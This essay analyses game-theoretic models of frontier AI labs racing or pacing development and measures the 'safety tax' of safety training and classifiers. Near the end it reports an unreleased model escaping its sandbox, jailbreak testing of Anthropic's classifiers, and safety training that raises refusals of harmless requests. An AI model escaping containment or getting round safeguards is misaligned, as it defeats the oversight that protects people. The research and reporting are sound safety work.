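When the firms are level, further progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 40 percent a year, of which 30 points come from customers it would take from its rival. The upper limit is therefore three years, when the hazard reaches 40 percent, and the lower limit is about 2.2 years. The chance of a disaster is 23 percent by the lower limit and 40 percent by the upper one. If neither firm could take customers from the other, both would stop after one year, with a 7 percent chance of a disaster by then. Competing firms in this example still hold back, but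 much later.

Neither firm goes beyond the upper limit, because each knows the other will respond. Once one firm stops there, the other has no reason to continue. The argument also works with more than two firms, since each firm that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice.

### Who stops first

The argument fails if a firm does not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. The first to stop then loses profits while the danger continues. Each firm wants both to stop but would rather go second, a situation economists call a war of attrition.

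Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard rate of 1 per year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. If both firms stop immediately, each is worth 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, each is worth 1.18 times that profit, and a firm that stops alone and is never noticed is worth 0.74 times.

Racing forever is an equilibrium if detection takes longer than 15 years on average. If detection is faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Such a long delay is tolerable because joint survival is worth much more than the race. Faster detection also shortens the time the firms hold out against each other.

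A bigger problem is that the rival might never stop, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational, in the sense of wanting to maximize its own profits, or certain to race forever. When detection takes two years on average, their formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9 percent | Both race forever in every equilibrium |
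| 9 to 17 percent | Rational firms may all stop at once or all race forever |
| Above 17 percent | An immediate stop is possible, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever |

If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other is rational, two rational firms race forever at most 4 percent of the time. The firms need so little trust in each other because the hazard is extreme. If the hazard falls from 1 to 0.6 a year, an equilibrium with stopping exists only if each firm believes its rival is at least 38 percent likely to be rational.

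When trust is low, faster detection can make it harder for firms to stop racing. Suppose the hazard is again 1 a year and each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. With an average detection delay of three years, two rational firms can both stop at the start. With a delay of one year, they cannot, because each would do better to race a little longer and see whether the other has stopped. With a delay of six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an arrangement that depended on both firms stopping at once.

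### Hidden models

Besides hiding a pause, a lab can hide progress by using a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. In the last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag L.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but the cheater keeps its lead, so the threat of a future race deters cheating only if the detection lag is short. Racing together is an equilibrium at every lag. Pacing together is also an equilibrium at every lag if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, but at no lag if it is below the lower cutoff.

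Between the cutoffs, the longest lag at which pacing can last rises steeply with the hazard. In the example with cutoffs of 5 and 10 percent, it is about 10 months at a constant hazard of 6 percent a year, two years at 7 percent and six years at 9 percent. If profits, discounting and the hazard all moved five times as fast, these lags would be a fifth as long. With a six-month lag between building a model and releasing it, pacing could then last only if the hazard was well above the lower cutoff.

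Lags may also become more dangerous during a long pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studied two rival countries and noted that computing power keeps growing while their models stop improving. In Gan's calibration, a follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader when the pause begins, but less than six months once the pause has lasted two years.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Amodei's November plan for legislation includes evaluators with employee-like access (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

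This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public knowledge of capabilities can be dangerous. In their model, teams learn how close the race is and then make a single choice, so the knowledge can only change how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns what its rival is doing in time to respond. Openness is therefore most useful to labs that can still change course.

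### The case for preemption

Fudenberg and Koh find that a greater danger makes restraint easier, but David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the danger has no effect on the decision to deploy.

Two players in his model can deploy AGI, which is worth V to them in total. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster in which each player loses D. The leader pays I to deploy, and the follower gets a share S of the value.

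- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers leading to following if the first expression is larger. The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values in which a player deploys first despite expecting a loss.

Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 8, AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each player would lose 200 in a disaster. A player prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than 10, but expects to gain from deploying only if it is worth more than 60. Between these thresholds is the suicide region, where players race even though they expect to lose. If AGI is worth 30, for example, the leader expects to lose 24 and the follower 40, so each tries to go first. Doubling the loss from a disaster to 400 leaves the first threshold at 10 but raises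 the second to 110, which makes the suicide region larger.

The careful player may have the strongest reason to race. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. If the loss from a disaster, D, is 200, deploying first also reduces its expected loss by 20. It would then rather lead than follow even if AGI had no economic value. Tan calls this the saviour premium. A lab could restrain itself only if it stopped believing that its own lead made the world safer, or if it expected its restraint to slow its rival too.

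The argument is weakest on that last possibility. Tan compares leading with following, so someone always deploys. If neither player deploys, both get zero, which is better than −24 or −40. With AGI worth 30 and a disaster causing a loss of 200, waiting is the better choice if there is more than a 40 percent chance that the other player then never deploys either. If the loss from disaster doubles, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again, and a larger one favours restraint.

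Tan anticipates part of this objection. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that a high enough risk turns the race into a coordination game, and Tan replies that they describe players who have not yet started racing. He assumes that once the race is under way, a rival will accelerate by default. This may be realistic for two governments that expect the loser to forfeit its sovereignty. It is less realistic for two companies if they can see each other slow down and can both keep selling their existing models.

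His result also weakens if the follower keeps more of the prize. In the example, if the follower gets a quarter, the prize must be worth 20 rather than 10 before leading becomes attractive. If the follower gets half, neither player has any reason to lead.

Tan warns that labs could pace themselves successfully for years and still race at the end. If monitoring proves that a rival is far from deployment, the leader can safely take its time. Near the end, though, the same monitoring could show a laggard that it is about to lose and prompt it to deploy an unsafe system.

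### Whether labs see enough danger

Leaders of two labs have said they would like everyone to slow down together. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Firms between the two cutoffs have these preferences, since each wants to hold back only if the other does.

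By September, Amodei (2026) had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that labs must also slow the growth of capabilities. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

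*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, while Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman have said only that it is not zero. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

Whether a 10 percent risk of disaster is enough to favor mutual restraint depends on how the harm of a disaster compares with the benefit of winning. In the forum post's calculation, someone who thinks the harm would be nine times the benefit should prefer mutual restraint once the risk exceeds 10 percent. If the harm and benefit are equal, the risk has to exceed 50 percent.

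A company that cares only about profit has less reason to slow down, because it counts only the loss of its own future earnings. The timing of the risk also matters. A 10 percent risk spread over a decade is a hazard of about 1 percent a year, while the same risk concentrated in 18 months is about 7 percent a year. With a constant hazard of 7 percent a year and a threshold moving at half of full speed, Fudenberg and Koh's condition allows pacing only if joint racing would make profits grow by less than about 15 percent a year.

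If joint racing would double profits every year, the risk over those 18 months would have to be about 40 percent to justify a slowdown. This figure is rough because the formulas assume that firms discount future profits faster than racing makes them grow. It also counts only growth from new capabilities. A lab that could keep finding customers for its existing models during a slowdown would give up less, so a smaller risk would justify slowing down.

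The required risk falls sharply if the slowdown is mild. If the threshold moves at nine tenths of full speed, a 10 percent risk over 18 months is enough to support pacing, even when racing would double profits every year. The risks that some lab leaders acknowledge could therefore justify a small slowdown on commercial grounds alone, if rivals could see it and would match it. A purely profit-seeking lab with the same beliefs would not halve its speed.

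## The view that restraint is survivable but achieves little alone: a calibrated model

A profit-seeking lab may accept a mild slowdown if its rivals slow down too. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also models a lab that slows down alone. That lab loses part of its chance of leading the market but keeps its business, and total risk falls by less than a third as much as it would if every lab accepted the same limit.

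The model's main inputs come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress. The example has three frontier companies, 18 months of very fast progress, and a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if nobody slows down. The group gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about both the speed and the danger. The model therefore assumes the 75 percent chance rather than deriving it. Gan also runs a version that assumes 25 percent, one forecasting group's estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

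### From research share to arrival date

Each lab keeps one research share, x, from start to finish. Its speed at any moment is

speed = φ × √(x × K)

K is the lab's compute, which doubles every six months. φ measures how much the lab's current model helps with research, and it rises tenfold by the end. If a lab with a 50 percent share takes 18 months, a lab with share x takes T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

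The number 1.83 is 2^(18/12) − 1. With x at 0.25, the right-hand side is 3.59 and T is 22.1 months, as in the earlier three-lab example. φ drops out of the formula because, at each level of capability, a slow lab gets as much help from its models as a fast one. Near a 50 percent share, each additional percentage point of research brings the finish forward by about three days.

### How delay lowers the danger

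As in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, each lab creates danger by operating its current model and by building a stronger one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers. If a lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, each month of that work removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and a year removes 64 percent.

The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. At full speed, three quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

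An extra month of delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow but also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. At a 50 percent research share, the added knowledge lowers H by 0.108 and the added exposure raises it by 0.026. Gan calls the net reduction in H the value of a month, V, and puts it at 8.3 percent (0.083). If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure and make a catastrophe more likely.

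### The contest for the prize

A lab's chance of winning the prize depends on when it finishes relative to the others:

p₁ = e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

This is called a logit contest. The contest sensitivity, κ, is 0.075 per month in the main version, so each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. If two rivals finish at the same time, a lab that finishes a year before them has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, and a lab that finishes a year after them has a 17 percent chance.

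Each lab tries to maximize

(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

B is the value of the business that every lab keeps, Π is the prize, worth 3B, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. When three labs are level, each expects 3B/3 + B = 2B if there is no catastrophe.

### Why the labs race

Finishing a month sooner raises the chance that a lab level with its rivals wins the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. That is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of the 2B the lab expects. Discounting adds another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent. Hurrying also adds 0.083 to the hazard of the lab's own work, but that work creates only a third of the industry's danger. The lab's chance of avoiding a catastrophe therefore falls by about 2.75 percent, which cancels the gain. So at a 50 percent research share, no lab can do better by speeding up or slowing down.

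For N labs, this balance is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, one half here. The right-hand side is the racing hurdle: a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces hazard by at least this much. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint profit would have a hurdle of just r, because it would count all of the danger and no lab could use it to get ahead of another.

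| What the labs take into account | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of the danger from their own work | 8.3 | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| The prize, and all the danger from their own work | 2.75 | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
| A third of the danger from their own work, with no reward for speed | 0.75 | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
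| All the danger, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

Removing the reward for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the first and last rows. But if the labs already counted all the danger from their own work, removing the reward would close only 39 percent of that same gap. In the 25 percent version, these figures are 69 and 20 percent. Competition for the prize is therefore a large part of why labs race in this model, but its share depends on whether they already count all the danger from their own work.

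The common rule in the last row nearly stops capability research for almost six years, which few governments would attempt. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe 47 percent.

The hurdle also rises with the number of labs. Two labs would each put 11 percent of their compute into research, while four would each put in 95 percent, which is all that remains after safety. Each new lab brings its own compute here, unlike in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

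### What restraint costs the lab

The next table applies these formulas to one lab that holds back while both rivals stay at 50 percent. These are new calculations, not results that Gan reports. The last two columns show how much value the lab loses if no catastrophe occurs.

| Research share | Delay | Chance of the prize | Loss if losers keep B | Loss if losers keep nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
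| 50 percent | None | 33.3 percent | None | None |
| 45 percent | 0.6 months | 32.3 percent | 1.5 percent | 3 percent |
| 25 percent | 4.1 months | 26.9 percent | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| 25 percent, with κ doubled | 4.1 months | 21.3 percent | 18 percent | 36 percent |
| 10 percent | 10.2 months | 18.9 percent | 22 percent | 43 percent |

A lab that gives up a tenth of its research compute loses very little. The loss is limited because even a lab with no chance of the prize would keep B, the business that losers retain, which is half the payoff it expected at the start. If B were worth as much as the prize, halving the lab's research share would lower its expected payoff by only 5 percent. If losers kept nothing, the same cut would raise the lab's chance of ruin from 67 to 73 percent.

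The lab's survival is partly an assumption. B stays the same however late the lab finishes, but a real lab that finished ten months late might lose many of its customers. Nobody goes bankrupt in this model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's.

The table also leaves out what the lab gains from lower risk. Halving its research raises the chance of no catastrophe from 25 to about 28 percent, which makes up for most of the commercial loss. With this gain and the delay in payment included, the lab's expected payoff falls by only about 1 percent. At a 10 percent research share, it falls by 5 percent. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, the first steps away from equilibrium reduce the payoff only slightly. If the danger were 25 percent and the contest just as sensitive, halving research would reduce the expected payoff by about 9 percent.

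Assuming that research shares stay constant exaggerates the losses of a lab that can change its mind. If a lab halved its research for the first six months and then returned to 50 percent, it would finish about three weeks late and have a 32 percent chance of the prize. The same cut from month 12 until the finish would delay it by two months, because the lab has much more compute by then. A lab could therefore test early, with little loss, whether its rivals would follow.

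### How sensitive the contest really is

Gan assumes that three labs choose a 50 percent research share, then works out how strongly the contest must reward speed (κ) to make that their best choice. Gan does not estimate κ from market data. If the labs believe that racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, only a strong reward for speed can explain why they race.

In the 25 percent version, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month. This implies a κ of about 0.01, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by only 1.12. If a lab halved its research, its chance of the prize would then fall from 33 to about 32 percent, whereas in the main version it falls to 27 percent. Labs racing at the same speed could therefore lose very different amounts by slowing down. If real labs race because they think the danger is small, the table overstates their losses from slowing down.

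The method fails altogether when the assumed danger is below about 12 percent. Discounting and the labs' neglect of the danger to others would then push research above 50 percent even with no prize. AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent fall below that level, though those estimates don't assume such a fast race. The method also fails if the fast period lasts less than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so hurrying avoids more exposure and a delay does less good.

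A smaller prize would only slightly change how much value a lab loses by holding back. A 50 percent racing share fixes only the product of κ and π, so if the prize were worth B instead of 3B, κ would have to double to explain the same race. A lab that halved its research would then have a 21 percent chance of the prize, but the lab's value would fall by 9 percent, close to the 10 percent in the main version.

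The assumed research share also matters little. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic put in about 60 percent in 2025. Fitting the model to a 75 percent share raises κ only from 0.075 to 0.082.

### What restraint does for total risk

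The table compares one lab's restraint with a rule that holds every lab to the same research share. Gan reports the last three rows. The first row is a calculation from the same model with the rivals fixed at 50 percent. Without any restraint, the total risk is 75 percent.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk under a common rule | Share of the common rule's gain |
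|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 50 percent | 72 percent | 66 percent | 30 percent |
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent | 30 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent | 28 percent |
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent | 27 percent |

Most of this pattern follows from each lab's limited share of the hazard. Each of the three labs creates a third of it, so a lab that removed its entire share would lower the risk from 75 to 60 percent if its rivals carried on as before. With five labs, the risk would fall only to 67 percent. In the last row, the lab's own restraint lowers the risk to about 61 percent, and its rivals' slowdown lowers it by another four points.

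An 18-point reduction is still a very large benefit for one company to provide, and is "little" only compared with what a common rule could do. The company gives up almost all of its chance at the prize, since it finishes about four years after its rivals.

The result also depends on each lab being a separate source of danger, which is not the case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Restraint can raise total risk if it comes at the wrong time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country whose rival keeps racing. A monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own work safer but the world less safe, because it slows the leader mainly near the end and lets the rival catch up when both have very capable models. Reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety avoids this problem by spreading the delay over the whole period.

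### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

The rivals in the three-lab model change speed only in response to competition, not out of caution. The restrained lab's safety improves their prospects equally whether they go fast or slow, so it doesn't affect their choice.

If one of three labs drops out of contention, each rival's chance of the prize rises from a third to a half. A month's head start then adds 1.9 percentage points to that chance instead of 1.7. But the payoff each rival expects, and could lose in a catastrophe, also rises from 2B to 2.5B, so the gain from a month falls from 2.5 to about 2.25 percent of that payoff. The rivals therefore slow down, cutting their research share from 50 to 35 percent. Since a modest change in incentives can shift their research share this much, their response is hard to predict.

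The remaining developers could speed up if the prize were smaller. If the prize were worth only half as much as the business, the value at risk would grow little when a competitor dropped out, and a month's head start would be worth 0.75 percent of that value instead of 0.71 percent.

For small changes among N level labs, the rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is below that value. With two labs, the other always slows down. With three, it does so only if the prize is worth more than three times the business, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times as much. Gan's main version has three labs and a prize of exactly 3B, which is right on the boundary, so a small cut by one lab produces almost no response.

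Even if all the labs promised to adopt the common rule's research share, the promise would not hold by itself, because each lab would gain by secretly speeding up. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that does not limit speed.

### Where the extra safety compute comes from

The risk figures above underestimate what a safety-minded lab could do, because Gan keeps safety at 5 percent of compute and gives any compute a lab takes out of research to its customers. If the lab moved that compute into safety instead, it would lose the same amount of time but produce more protection.

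The lab could also take compute for safety from serving customers, which wouldn't delay its later models. The next table combines the formulas in Gan's papers on the race and on compute allocation and applies them to one of three labs. The estimates are not Gan's, and they assume the rivals stay at a 50 percent research share and don't copy the lab's safety work.

| What the lab does | Customers' share | Delay | Chance of the prize | Total risk |
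|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 percent | None | 33 percent | 75 percent |
| Moves 25 points from research to customers | 70 percent | 4.1 months | 27 percent | 72 percent |
| Moves 25 points from research to safety | 45 percent | 4.1 months | 27 percent | 65 percent |
| Moves 25 points from customers to safety | 20 percent | None | 33 percent | 67 percent |

Taking the compute from customers reduces risk almost as much as taking it from research, and the lab keeps its place in the race. But the lab would have to give up sales, and the lost revenue has no consequences in the model because compute grows at a fixed rate.

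Suppose instead that revenue pays for half of the lab's compute and falls by a third, which is the loss of value to customers by Gan's measure. The lab would have a sixth less compute and finish about a month late, and its chance of the prize would be just under 32 percent. It would still lose much less than if it had taken the compute from research.

A lab that serves few paying customers has less room to do this. Gan infers from Anthropic's financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Taking 25 percentage points from customers would almost end its sales. Gan concludes that such a lab should take extra safety compute from research, since its customers already want more than it can supply.

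The lab could do more by sharing its safety methods, since two thirds of the danger comes from its rivals. If every lab's safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their current speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs that feel safer race harder, so they would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

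### Early restraint and a late start

Safety work takes the least compute at the beginning, when the lab has little to divert, and the knowledge it produces protects every later model. In a version with a single lab, Gan compares two plans that leave customers equally worse off. Devoting about 15 percent of compute to safety throughout lowers the lab's own risk from 75 to 58 percent. Starting with more than a third and returning to 5 percent by halfway through the capability gain lowers it to 51 percent.

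The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when more capable AI could help with alignment. The disagreement over timing depends on whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a year-long pause lowers risk most when it begins at the start, if those lessons still apply. If half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end and safety research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start is month 9 of 18. Pausing then lowers risk by 48 points, only 3 more than pausing at the start.

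The same paper shows how a lab can start late without falling further behind. A lab that begins τ months after its rivals can follow their path exactly, τ months later, with a research share of

x = 50 percent × 2^(−τ/6)

After a six-month wait, the lab needs only 25 percent of its compute for research, because its compute has doubled. After a year, it needs 12.5 percent.

Suppose one lab puts all of its compute into safety for a year and then follows the path its rivals took. If it keeps 5 percent of its compute in safety while it does so, it has 82.5 percent left to serve customers. Its own work then carries a 9 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. With both rivals still racing, this would lower the total risk to about 61 percent, almost as low as one lab can achieve alone.

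The lab would stay exactly a year behind, with a 17 percent chance of the prize. But its capability would be far behind for much of that time, and it would have made only a tenth of the total gain when its rivals finished. It would also have no sales during the first year but would still have to double its compute twice. A lab with rich backers might manage this, but one that depends on its customers probably could not.

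Copying could make up some of the difference. The three-lab model leaves it out, but Gan's two-country model includes it. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's work, but it has less to copy as the gap closes. A restrained lab that fell behind could also benefit from copying, though the last part of the gap would be the hardest to close.

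### Publishing capability research

Gan finds one way besides a common rule to make the labs slow down to the jointly best pace, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. They would then all work from the same frontier, and a discovery by one lab would help its rivals just as much. No lab could get ahead, so each would have a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it did.

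Publication would also make each lab count the full danger. When three labs share a frontier, each lab's research contributes a third of the progress and a third of the danger. Each lab therefore weighs the whole danger of finishing a month sooner against the whole benefit, as it would under a common rule. The hurdle falls from 8.3 to 0.25 percent a month, compared with 0.75 percent if the labs kept separate frontiers and only the reward for speed disappeared.

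This works only if publication is complete and prompt. A lab that published three months late could stay up to three months ahead, which would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 38.5 percent. Labs could also keep their best work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower use of the same incentive. Labs would reserve perhaps 25 percent of their compute for safety research and, with limited exceptions, publish the results and code. A lab that used this compute for capability work would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

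Publication does not protect an individual lab in the same way. If only one lab published its capability research, it would help its rivals catch up while they kept their own discoveries secret, and they would still have every reason to race each other.

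## How large the safety tax is, and whether safety can pay for itself

Almost all of the models so far assume that safety slows a lab down or costs it money, and the size of that cost is also an assumption. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that some parts of the safety tax have fallen close to zero. Other parts may be large, but few public figures exist for them.

### Capability lost in training

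Labs often make a model safer by training it further, for example on harmful requests paired with refusals, but this can weaken its other abilities. Amanda Askell and others first studied the loss in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). This loss has since become a particular concern for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

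Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested three mid-sized reasoning models that anyone can download. They trained each one on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. In one data set, DirectRefusal, a short fixed thought precedes each refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the model reasons at length first. Huang and colleagues then measured accuracy in mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions. These are the results for their main model:

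| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 percent | 16.7 percent |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 percent | 60.4 percent |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3 percent | 30.8 percent |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5 percent | 0.8 percent |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered its scores much less but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

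The loss also varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on the science questions by only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had produced the SafeChain examples. The third model's score fell by eight points with no gain in safety, as its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

These experiments were simple. The SafeChain training took 15 minutes on eight chips, and a frontier lab would work much harder to find data that did less damage. SafeChain reported that its data improved some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm this.

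Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid the loss. One method freezes the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) sorted training examples into four groups by how much they were likely to interfere with the model's other abilities, then trained on each group separately. The groups expected to interfere more did more damage to general knowledge, so a lab can predict which examples will do the most damage before it uses them. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a computer can check.

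Safety training can also start earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if its safety tax is low and it fits into their existing training process.

The size of the tax depends partly on its definition. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the safer model's score from the original model's, so the tax is negative if the score improves. *SAVeR²* counts only losses and treats any improvement as a tax of zero. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much less useful a model's answers to harmless requests become, and compares this loss across languages. A model that kept its exam scores but refused more harmless requests would have zero tax under the *SAVeR²* definition but a positive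 tax under the third.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, finds no basis for assuming that making a model safer must make it less useful. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative. That seems right for the kinds of safety training tested so far, which mostly teach a model what to refuse. Nobody knows whether it will hold for the training needed to make a much more capable model trustworthy.

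### The cost of screening conversations

A lab can also use a separate AI system, called a classifier, to screen a model's conversations. Anthropic uses classifiers to try to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers use compute and sometimes block harmless requests.

Safeguards have quickly come to refuse fewer harmless requests and use less compute. Anthropic's research announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. But it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of compute. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), tested an improved version on 5,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot. That version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and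 the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then rebuilt the system in three steps:

- They used a single classifier to read each answer together with the question. Attackers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the classifier cost 50 percent more than the old system, or roughly 36 percent of the cost of running the model.
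- They had a cheap classifier check everything and pass about a tenth of conversations to a more accurate one. With other engineering improvements, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, to roughly 7 percent.
- They replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, which reads the internal activity that the model produces anyway while answering. The whole system then cost about 1 percent.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the 1 percent figure. The 36 and 7 percent figures are estimates from multiplying the reported changes. Over a month of real use, the final system refused 5 in every 10,000 harmless requests, compared with 38 for the earlier version.

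Protection improved as this part of the safety tax fell, so it depended more on engineering than on any fixed trade-off between safety and usefulness. In 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness in the final system and no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most harmful questions. However, Anthropic tested its own product, and attackers keep adapting. Expert attackers did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe. The classifiers also cover a narrow set of dangers and cannot stop a model from misbehaving inside the lab before release.

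### Compute, staff and time

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research and development compute went to safety, and the share of staff working on safety also seems to be low. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at AI companies and compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

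Such figures show what labs choose to spend on safety, which may be much less than they would need to spend to be safe. A company that employs one safety researcher pays almost no safety tax and may be very dangerous. The categories are also vague, because teaching a model to follow instructions can count as safety work or as ordinary product development.

Recent figures for testing time are harder to find, and GPT-3's delay is now mainly of historical interest. But labs have started applying safeguards earlier, while a model is still in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes sandboxes to isolate models during research, and close monitoring when staff use them.

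These safeguards could cost much more than a classifier on a finished product. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that labs should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Writing them mainly takes staff time if training can continue meanwhile, but the lab also loses research time if training has to wait. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

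How much such a rule slows a developer depends on how widely it applies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, finds that final training runs use a small share of a developer's research and development compute. Frontier labs spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work. A check on the final run alone would therefore interrupt only a small part of the research, while a check on every experiment could slow all of it.

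### From measured costs to months

Gan's formula can convert a loss of research compute into a delay. It assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, which is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year.

The table applies the formula to a lab that splits its compute evenly between research and customers, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, and spends 6 percent of the research half on safety. This leaves 47 percent of its total compute for capability research. The lab takes the compute for every extra safeguard from that 47 percent and continues to serve the same customers. These calculations are new and assume a race that would otherwise last about 18 months.

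| Safety measure | Capability research as a share of all compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that add 23.7 percent to the cost of serving customers | Falls from 47 to 35 percent | 1.7 months |
| Classifiers that add 1 percent | Falls from 47 to 46.5 percent | 2 days |
| Safety's share of research and development rises from 6 to 12 percent | Falls from 47 to 44 percent | 11 days |
| Safety's share of research and development rises from 6 to 25 percent | Falls from 47 to 37.5 percent | 1.3 months |
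| All capability research stops for the first month | Zero for a month, then 47 percent | 11 days |
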